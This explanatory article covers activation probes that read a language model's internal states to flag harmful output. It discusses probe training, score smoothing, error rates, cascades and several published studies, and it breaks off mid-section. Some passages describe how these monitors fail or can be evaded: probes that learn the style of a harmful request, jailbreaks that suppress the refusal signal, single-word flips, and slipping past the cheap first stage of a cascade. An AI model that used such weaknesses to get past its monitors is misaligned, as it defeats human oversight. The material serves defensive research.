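# Critic models that read a language model's activations to predict harmful output

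## How a small classifier reads a language model's activations

Critic models are small classifiers that read a large language model's internal activations while it writes and estimate whether its output is harmful or becoming harmful. Researchers usually call them probes or activation monitors. Developers train the critic separately from the language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic built at the company Reflection AI that has about 350,000 parameters and reads Beam, a language model with roughly 500 billion. Anthropic has built a critic to guard Claude, and Google runs critics on Gemini. Critics are appealing largely because they need little extra computation, as they reuse work the language model has already done.

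### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on software for running probes in live systems, describes the residual stream as the standard place to attach a probe. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. In Beam, each activation holds 5,120 numbers.

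A token's activation vector depends on its context. By the middle layers, the vector for "powder" in a cake recipe differs from the vector for "powder" in instructions for a bomb, because the layers have mixed in information from earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations hold rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to human readers. A classifier can still use them as long as harmful and harmless text produce vectors in different regions of the activation space.

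The main model writes one token at a time. It processes the prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Each step produces new activations for the newest token at every layer. A 400-token answer therefore gives a critic about 400 chances to flag harmful output, nearly all before the answer is complete.

### The linear probe

The simplest critic is a linear probe. It takes an activation *h* and computes a score:

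*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation *h*, and *b* is a single learned number. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight, adds up the products and adds *b* to get a score *s*. A sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. The system raises a flag when this value passes a threshold that its operators chose beforehand. Because the sigmoid always rises with *s*, they can set an equivalent threshold on the raw score instead.

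The probe's weights define one direction in the space of possible activations, and its threshold sets a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. The region beyond the boundary is the probe's estimate of which activations accompany harmful output. A text drifts toward harm when its activations move toward that region, token by token.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the usual training recipe. They collect texts with harmful or harmless labels, run each one through the main model, and store the activations from a layer near the middle. They then adjust the probe's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and predicted probability *p*, that loss is

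−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

which stays small when *p* is near the label and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. The main model stays frozen throughout, so none of its weights change. A linear probe on one layer of Beam would have 5,121 numbers to learn. Many critics are more elaborate and put a small neural network, or some form of memory, in front of the final score, but the frozen main model and the threshold remain.

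The probe is trained to separate harmful text from harmless text, and it can use any feature that distinguishes the two. If the harmful examples happen to share slang or a subject, the probe can end up detecting that instead of harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which studies such detectors, lists among their risks that biases in the data could lead to heavier moderation of certain linguistic styles or topics.

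Linear probes began as a tool for studying neural networks. Alain and Bengio (2016) attached them to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many points without influencing it, and found that image classes became easier to separate in deeper layers.

Probes need little computation because the language model has already produced the activations they read. AI researchers call monitoring "same-pass" when it uses only what the model computes during ordinary generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times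 as many.

Arithmetic is only part of the critic's overhead. Alfano and colleagues measured a live system with 64 simultaneous users that held each token until the critic had scored it. When the critic ran on the same processors as Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the critic on its own additional processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

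### Three questions for a critic

A critic can score a user's prompt for harmfulness before the main model writes anything. Kramár and colleagues do this for requests to Gemini that might support a cyberattack. The score comes as early as possible, but it reflects only what the user asked for. The main model may still refuse or give harmless help.

A critic can judge whether the text so far is harmful by scoring each new token in the context of everything before it. Cunningham and colleagues built their probe to do this, so it can flag a reply that starts out harmless but later becomes dangerous.

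Predicting whether harm is about to begin requires labels that mark the onset, the token at which harmful content starts. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for dialogue, labels a point in the text as positive only if the onset lies within a fixed number of tokens ahead, called the horizon. With an onset at token 120 and a horizon of 20, the positive examples run from token 100 to token 120. The aim is to act before anyone sees the harmful content. A value function instead estimates from the current state how close all the remaining output will come to harm.

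A critic's training labels strongly affect what it can detect. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of critics with the same architecture. In each pair, one critic learned from a label for every chunk of a conversation (a single request, action or explanation), and the other learned from one label for the whole conversation. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, critics trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while those trained on whole-conversation labels scored 0.64. The whole-conversation critics were slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained harm anywhere, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. So a critic can be very good at recognising a harmful conversation but poor at finding the harmful part, which matters if the system is supposed to step in at the right moment.

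Flagging harmful output in time is hard even with the better labels. Of 2,828 harmful conversations in the same team's test, the classifier first flagged 795 after the first harmful chunk and never flagged 168.

### Smoothing the scores

Scores for single tokens are noisy. One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text, and if any token above the threshold triggers a flag, one odd word is enough. Many critics therefore smooth their scores with an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average that weights recent tokens most:

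*m*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁

Here *s*ₜ is the score of the newest token, *m*ₜ₋₁ is the previous average and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues use a weight of 0.5 and start the average at 0. Six tokens with made-up scores show the effect:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

With a threshold of 2.4 and no smoothing, the system would raise a flag at token 2 because of a single spike. With smoothing, the average rises only to 2 at the spike, so the system doesn't raise a flag until token 5, when a sustained run of 3s pushes the average above the threshold, even though every score in that run is lower than the spike.

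Smoothing with an exponential moving average (EMA) delays the flag. The run of 3s starts at token 4, and the flag comes one token later. A smaller weight on each new score smooths more but lengthens the delay. At 0.3, it would take four 3s in a row to reach the same threshold, instead of two. Cunningham and colleagues chose an EMA for live use partly because the system has to store only one number between tokens, while a plain average over a sliding window would need a buffer of past scores. Alfano and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a critic that learns what to remember, using a recurrent memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token.

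### Errors, thresholds and rare harm

A critic produces a false positive when it flags a harmless case and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, though either may stay the same.

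To compare critics without settling on a threshold, researchers use a measure with the unlovely name AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

*S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are the scores of a harmful and a harmless text, respectively. If two harmful texts score 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

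A critic with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice, because harm is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful and a critic catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags almost 50,000 harmless conversations, so about one flag in 556 is correct. At a rate of 0.05%, with the same 90 catches, it flags about 500 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in seven is correct. The critic's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how it performs at very low false positive rates, whereas AUROC averages its performance over all false positive rates.

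Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a critic for an agent, a language model that uses software tools. Some of the tool results contained planted malicious instructions, and the critic had to predict whether the agent would carry them out in any of ten attempts at the same task. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as having too few, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a critic that normally caught half of such cases would be very unlikely to miss all 38.

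Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, by Gao's calculation. Scores for neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real figure for a long answer is hard to calculate. It is therefore sensible to measure false alarms over whole conversations, as Alfano and colleagues did. They set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set kept apart from the training data. These thresholds flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in their test set and 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source.

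That gap is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a critic and the data it is later applied to. The shift helped the critic here, but it probably hurt the one in Gao's experiment, since thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

### After a flag

An operator has to decide what the system does when a score triggers a flag, and that choice affects how many false alarms are acceptable.

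When a critic predicts harmful output, the simplest response is to stop the reply. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that checks the first few tokens of a reply and, if the probe's output exceeds 0.5, halts the reply and substitutes a refusal. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also allows for masking the offending text or re-routing the request, as well as blocking. Khatri notes that vLLM, a widely used engine for serving language models, finishes a whole processing step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually gets out. Operators must also decide what happens when the critic is slow or crashes. Khatri's software can either let the text continue or cut it off.

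In a cascade, a critic that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more. The user notices nothing when the critic escalates a harmless case, so Cunningham and colleagues can tolerate a much higher false positive rate at that stage than they could if every flag led to a refusal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the same approach inside the company, with activation classifiers that check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that need more compute.

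The system can also steer the main model toward a safe reply by changing its activations during generation. One practical reason to label chunks separately is that steering requires the critic's score to fall again once the reply is safe. Otherwise, the system will keep intervening even when the model is refusing.

### Guard models and refusal training

The main alternative to a critic is a guard model, a separate language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that checks the text of the conversation. A guard works with any main model, including one whose activations the customer can't access. But Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Li and colleagues also object that if the guard runs only after a passage is complete, the user may already have read the harmful part.

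On accuracy the evidence is mixed. Alfano and colleagues compared their critic with Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which they prompted with their cyber policy. Their headline result is that the critic caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The fuller results, all at the setting that aims for 5% false alarms per conversation, look less lopsided:

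| | Critic | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful isolated requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless isolated requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The critic is clearly better than Kimi K3 at locating harm inside a long conversation, even allowing for its extra false alarms on chunks. The two perform similarly when judging whole conversations. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models ranked cases better than the critic when false positives had to stay below 10%. The comparison also somewhat favoured the critic, because it had trained on about a million labelled chunks from the same kinds of source as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and a single call per chunk.

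Engels, one of the researchers behind the Gemini probes, thinks an LLM is usually the better choice for classification, but lists speed and cost among the reasons to prefer a probe. The results so far seem to support this view. Probes and LLM classifiers also combine well because they use different evidence. A critic's weights fit the activations of one main model, so the critic can't simply be moved to another.

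In refusal training, developers adjust the main model's weights until it declines harmful requests. This adds no separate monitor and no extra computation when the model runs. Kramár and colleagues consider current methods of this kind too weak to rely on, since attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply anyway. A critic adds a second obstacle for attackers without changing the main model's behaviour.

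To estimate how much the critic hinders attackers, Alfano and colleagues ran it on recorded attacks that had already beaten Beam's own safeguards. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. With the critic, the share of all attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. Shade got no feedback from the critic during the attacks, so these figures apply to attackers who do not know the critic is there.

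## Detecting high-stakes conversations in Llama models

Some critics detect conversations in which a mistake would do serious damage, whether or not anyone intends harm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the main model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Requests for medical or investment advice can qualify, as can requests for help with money laundering, so a flag means only that the conversation deserves a closer look.

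The main model was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. The probes read layer 31, which the team chose by cross-validation, repeatedly training probes on part of the data and testing them on the rest to compare layers.

### Training data written by GPT-4o

The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the training examples. When they asked directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on the same subject and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students find that a chemical plant is dumping untreated waste into the sea, while another teacher's school composting project is losing volunteers. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the messages in each pair as similar as possible.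 The messages varied in length, tone and style, and were in English, French, German and Hindi.

GPT-4o also rated each message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its confidence in that rating. The team dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They trained a classifier that only counts words, and it reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Its best predictors included "crisis" for high stakes and "minor" for low stakes. The team then removed the examples with the most confounding words, which left about 8,000.

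The team tested on six existing datasets, which they kept out of the training data for the main results. They used parts of four of them to choose the probe design and the prompts for rival monitors. These four covered harmful requests to a chatbot, software tool use, medical reports and conversations between doctors and patients. The team used the other two only for the final test. One contained 540 social media posts related to mental health, and the other contained 1,513 prompts from Aya Redteaming, a multilingual collection written to elicit harmful replies.

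GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, which the team balanced so that half of each was high-stakes. When team members labelled small samples by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time, so the labels look reasonable. The team again discarded conversations rated in the middle of the scale, which makes the test easier than real traffic, where some cases are borderline.

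### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe can score every token, but the team needed one verdict for each conversation, so they had to combine the token scores, which is called pooling. In the table below, *s*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ is the score of token *t* in a conversation of *n* tokens. The last column applies each pooling method to the six made-up scores from the earlier smoothing example: 0, 4, 0, 3, 3, 3.

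| Method | Pooled score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* | 2.17 |
| Last token | *s*ₙ | 3 |
| Maximum | max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (*s*ᵢ + … + *s*ᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / *k* over all starting points *i* | 3 with *k* = 2 |
| Softmax | Σₜ *a*ₜ*s*ₜ, where *a*ₜ = e^(*s*ₜ/φ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/φ) | 2.61 with φ = 5 |
| Attention | Σₜ *a*ₜ*v*ₜ, where *a*ₜ = e^(*q*ₜ) / Σⱼ e^(*q*ⱼ) | 2.17 if *v*ₜ = *s*ₜ and every *q*ₜ is equal |

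The softmax method takes a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more. This average approaches the plain mean as the temperature φ rises and the maximum as φ falls. The team used φ = 5 for the softmax and a window of *k* = 40 tokens for the rolling means.

An attention probe learns two sets of weights. One produces *q*ₜ = *w*_q · *h*ₜ, which determines how much a token counts, and the other *v*ₜ = *w*_v · *h*ₜ, which measures how high-stakes the token looks. In one of the team's examples, "jammer" had a high stakes score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes. A softmax probe could not have weighted the tokens this way, because it always gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens.

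The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best, with only small differences between them. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 0.95, and the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the final test sets. The last-token probe did consistently poorly, which McKenzie and colleagues think is because judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation. The max probe came close to the best methods on the doctor–patient conversations, where the stakes may depend on specific words.

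This ranking may not carry over to other tasks. A plain mean dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a very long input, which matters for Google's classifiers that detect cyber misuse of Gemini.

### Probes against language-model monitors

The team compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned language-model monitors. They gave each prompted model the conversation and compared the probabilities of it answering "high-stakes" and "low-stakes". To make the fine-tuned monitors, they replaced a model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the same synthetic data as the probes.

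The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets. Similar probes averaged 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The best monitor was Llama-3.3-70B with a suitable prompt. McKenzie and colleagues give its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of its lead is unclear. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also beat the Llama-3.3-70B probe, which beat every 1-billion-parameter monitor and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B.

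When set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The probe catches far more high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, so the team suggests using it at that rate as the first stage of a cascade.

The team estimates that an attention probe performs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate Llama-3.1-8B monitor performs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. A separate run of Llama-3.3-70B performs about 8.5 million times as many operations as the probe.

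The probes' performance varied a lot between datasets. On Aya Redteaming, they beat every monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health posts, almost every monitor beat the probes, which raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" The team doesn't know why the probes did so much worse than the other monitors there. In the tool-use data, the probes missed cases where the stakes depended on how a company was using the model. For example, a routine-looking request for a stock price can be high-stakes if the answer feeds into live trading, where an error can be expensive.

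In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B's. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so the probe had an advantage over those models. Still, someone could label 256 conversations in a few days, and retraining a probe takes little compute.

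### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model monitor, which uses more compute. The probe scored every conversation, and the system sent the fraction with scores closest to the median to the language model. The final score for those conversations was the average of the two monitors' scores. The rest kept the probe's score.

For most pairings, combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. The combined system matched the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's performance on all the conversations while having that model check only 40% of them. Even a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which alone did worse than the probe, improved the result, so the two probably made different mistakes. But adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the results much worse, and no combination beat running the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on everything.

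The team does not recommend this routing rule for live use. In their balanced test sets, the median score fell near the boundary between high and low stakes. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is ordinary, and the rule would send mostly ordinary conversations to the larger model. Production cascades, such as the one that guards Claude, instead forward conversations that look suspicious.

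### Three benchmarks and their F1 scores

In the September 2026 version of *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi returned to detecting harm, using Llama-3.1-8B as the main model. Their critic is a six-layer neural network that reads the main model's final-layer activation at the last token of the text, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They report that the critic has 12.6 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list imply about 13.9 million. Either figure is less than 0.2% of the main model's parameter count.

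They measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the critic flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high. A critic with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of just 18%.

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
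| WildJailbreak | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The two lower scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on how common harm is in the test set. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that about 55% of its dataset's labels are unsafe. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues counted 53.9% unsafe in the released AEGIS 2.0 test file. At those rates, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 70%. The precision and recall on AEGIS 2.0 also imply that the critic flagged roughly 16% of safe prompts, which is far too many for a system that blocks users on its own.

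The critic did well for its size against guard models. On AEGIS 2.0, it beat WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%), which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, it trailed WildGuard (84.4%) and the strongest guard, BeaverDam (89.9%). The guards' scores came from earlier papers. The critic was trained on examples from the same datasets it was tested on, an advantage that general-purpose guards such as Llama Guard lack, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system would do better on unfamiliar requests.

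### Why one benchmark gives 99%

A high score is easier to get on WildJailbreak because a language model wrote its prompts and each prompt's label follows from the type of request it was meant to be, which leaves less room for human disagreement. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi also used only the direct requests, about 100,000 of the 261,000 prompts, and left out those that disguise their intent. The 99% score therefore doesn't measure how well jailbreaks are detected, despite the benchmark's name. Most readers could easily tell one of the direct harmful requests, for insider information to make illegal trades, from one of the harmless ones, about what triggered the Troubles in Northern Ireland.

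*WildTeaming at Scale* explains that the dataset's harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in form, so a critic can't succeed just by recognising how harmful requests are usually phrased. The two kinds of prompt may still differ in vocabulary or subject.

The other two benchmarks have noisier labels. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a BeaverTails case was safe, and *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports about 74% agreement for AEGIS 2.0. These rates suggest that many cases are hard to classify. A critic's score could still exceed them, since a majority vote is usually more reliable than one annotator.

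Alderete and colleagues found more direct evidence of the problem when they audited AEGIS 2.0's released files. Of the 1,964 test prompts, 219 also appeared in the training data, and 34 of those had the opposite label there. A critic that memorised the training data would get those 34 wrong. The other 185 make the test easier, because a critic can memorise their labels during training. The audit doesn't show how much either effect changed the 83.5%.

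The labels in BeaverTails apply to question–answer pairs, and the same question can appear with both safe and unsafe answers. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi describe training on activations from prompts. If their critic saw only the question, it could not tell these cases apart. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of safety judges that follow written policies, attributes most of the label disagreements in its BeaverTails sample to the dataset's focus on question–answer pairs and to differences between harm categories.

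The high-stakes probes scored above 0.99 AUROC on new synthetic examples and 0.95 on Anthropic's set of harmful requests, but 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, where human annotators agreed only 58% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from ambiguous labels, and a better critic would not remove that part.

### Harmfulness or something correlated with it

A high score on test examples from a critic's training dataset doesn't show that the critic detects harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the final-layer activations of several models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test examples from the training datasets, but a much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well.

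The team then rewrote harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the form, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The Llama-3.1-8B classifier labelled only 20.6% of one set of rewritten requests as harmless. When the team rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the figure rose to 96.0%, so the classifier had evidently learned the style of a harmful request.

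Wang and colleagues' training data made this mistake likely. It paired harmful requests with ordinary questions and instructions from other datasets, so the classifier never had to learn that harmless requests can take the same form as harmful ones. The experiment shows that critics will use such cues when the training data allows it, but the activations may still contain information about harm. WildJailbreak's lookalike prompts should weaken this particular cue.

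A harder test is to leave an entire dataset out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets and a linear probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the same layer that Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi used. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Another classifier identified each prompt's source dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. If one dataset is entirely harmful and another entirely harmless, a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source.

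Fomin tried to fix the problem by removing the directions that best identified the datasets, but average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. This suggests that those directions also carry information about harm. An AUROC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so the probe had learned something that transfers to new datasets. But at a fixed threshold, it caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when it had not been trained on that dataset.

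Safety classifiers that read text instead of activations can fail in the same way when trained on a narrow benchmark. Alderete and colleagues trained small language models on AEGIS 2.0, and these beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's own test. But the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful, while the prompted model wrongly flagged 2% to 3%.

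A critic that reads activations may detect that the main model is preparing to refuse, rather than that the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. A critic that relies on the refusal signal could score well on direct requests, where the two signals usually occur together, but miss those jailbreaks. The test on WildJailbreak's direct requests can't rule out that the critic relies on refusal.

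Prompting the main model can help a critic transfer to unfamiliar datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the request, read the activation at the end of the instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply. This raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 percentage points. On two of the three models, asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The gain therefore came mostly from asking for a classification at all, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures true harmfulness.

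The high-stakes study provides better evidence on this question than a 99% F1 on one dataset, because its probes were trained on synthetic messages and then worked on six outside datasets, where they far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics. But McKenzie and colleagues found that a single word could make their attention probe misclassify a message. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they deleted "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a serious request, as could placing it after a harmless one, such as a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

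## The activation classifier that guards Claude

Anthropic first guarded Claude with classifiers that read text. Claude models wrote the training examples, following a "constitution" of plain-language rules that allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. To reduce the added cost, Anthropic's researchers looked for ways to reuse Claude's own computations.

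### Probes and retrained layers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared two ways to classify harmful output using the main model's activations. One was a linear probe, and the other was a copy of the main model's last layer, or last few layers, retrained as a classifier. The copy starts from activations the main model has already computed, and retraining it leaves the main model's replies unchanged. The team decided against training the main model to classify, partly because that could harm its other abilities and would make the safeguard harder to patch.

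The main model came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the critics had to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The team trained the critics on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and never gave them the model's replies. For comparison, the team also trained four smaller models from the same family as ordinary text classifiers. These took between 0.6% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model.

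The team tried three kinds of probe. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average. The exponential moving average (EMA) probe is trained in the same way, but in use it scores each token separately, smooths the scores with a weight of 0.5 and takes the highest smoothed value. For the suffix probe, the team added a question to the end of the prompt about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then read the activation of the final token.

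The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that human attackers had used successfully against Claude 3.5 models. Many of the harmless prompts looked dangerous. The team used a version of AUROC that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Critic | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Accuracy |
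|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest text classifier (0.6%) |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% text classifier |

The compute figures for the mean probe, the EMA probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, but the ranking is still informative. The mean and EMA probes differ only in how they combine information across tokens, yet the mean probe did far worse. The team thinks this is because averaging over a long prompt dilutes a short dangerous passage. Mean pooling worked well in the high-stakes study, perhaps because high stakes usually affect a whole conversation.

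Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. On examples like their training data, the retrained layers also did worse than smaller models with the same test accuracy. The team suspects that a classifier built on a larger model performs better on unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers then used each cheap critic as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size model, retrained as a classifier, as the second. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the average cost is

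*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

A cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as the main model if its EMA probe uses 0.1%, its second stage uses 100%, and the probe passes on 5% of prompts. Cascades that began with the EMA probe or the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The EMA probe was the best first stage when the compute budget was below 5%.

No one had attacked these critics directly. The human attackers had worked against other Claude models, without knowing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be easier to defeat than separate classifiers in a direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. A cascade adds another risk, since an attacker who gets past the low-compute first stage never faces the stronger second one.

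### One label for a whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published in January 2026, extends the idea from prompts to whole exchanges, which include the user's messages and Claude's reply. Reading them together matters because a reply can look harmless on its own but clearly harmful next to the request. The critic also has to score the reply while Claude is still writing it.

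Training is complicated by the fact that each exchange in the training data has a single label for whether it contains harmful content anywhere. In use, the critic must classify every prefix, meaning all the text up to the current token.

Suppose that two exchanges share the same harmless first 200 tokens. One then turns into instructions for a weapon and has the label 1. The other stays harmless and has the label 0. The activations over the shared opening are identical, so the probe must assign both exchanges the same probability of harm, *p*. If a share *q* of the exchanges with this opening end in harm, the average cross-entropy loss at each token of the opening is

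−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The derivative of this expression is zero when *p* = *q*. Here *q* is 0.5, so ordinary training pushes the probe toward predicting a 50% probability of harm throughout harmless text.

As a forecast, 50% would be correct, since half of these exchanges turn harmful. But Anthropic wanted a critic that judges the text so far, to avoid interrupting harmless replies that start like harmful ones. Reflection AI's team dealt with a similar problem by labelling each chunk of a conversation separately. Cunningham and colleagues kept the whole-exchange labels and changed the training loss in two ways.

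### A 16-token average

The first change was to average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Researchers call these raw scores logits. If *s*ₜ is the logit at token *t*, the average is

*s̄*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

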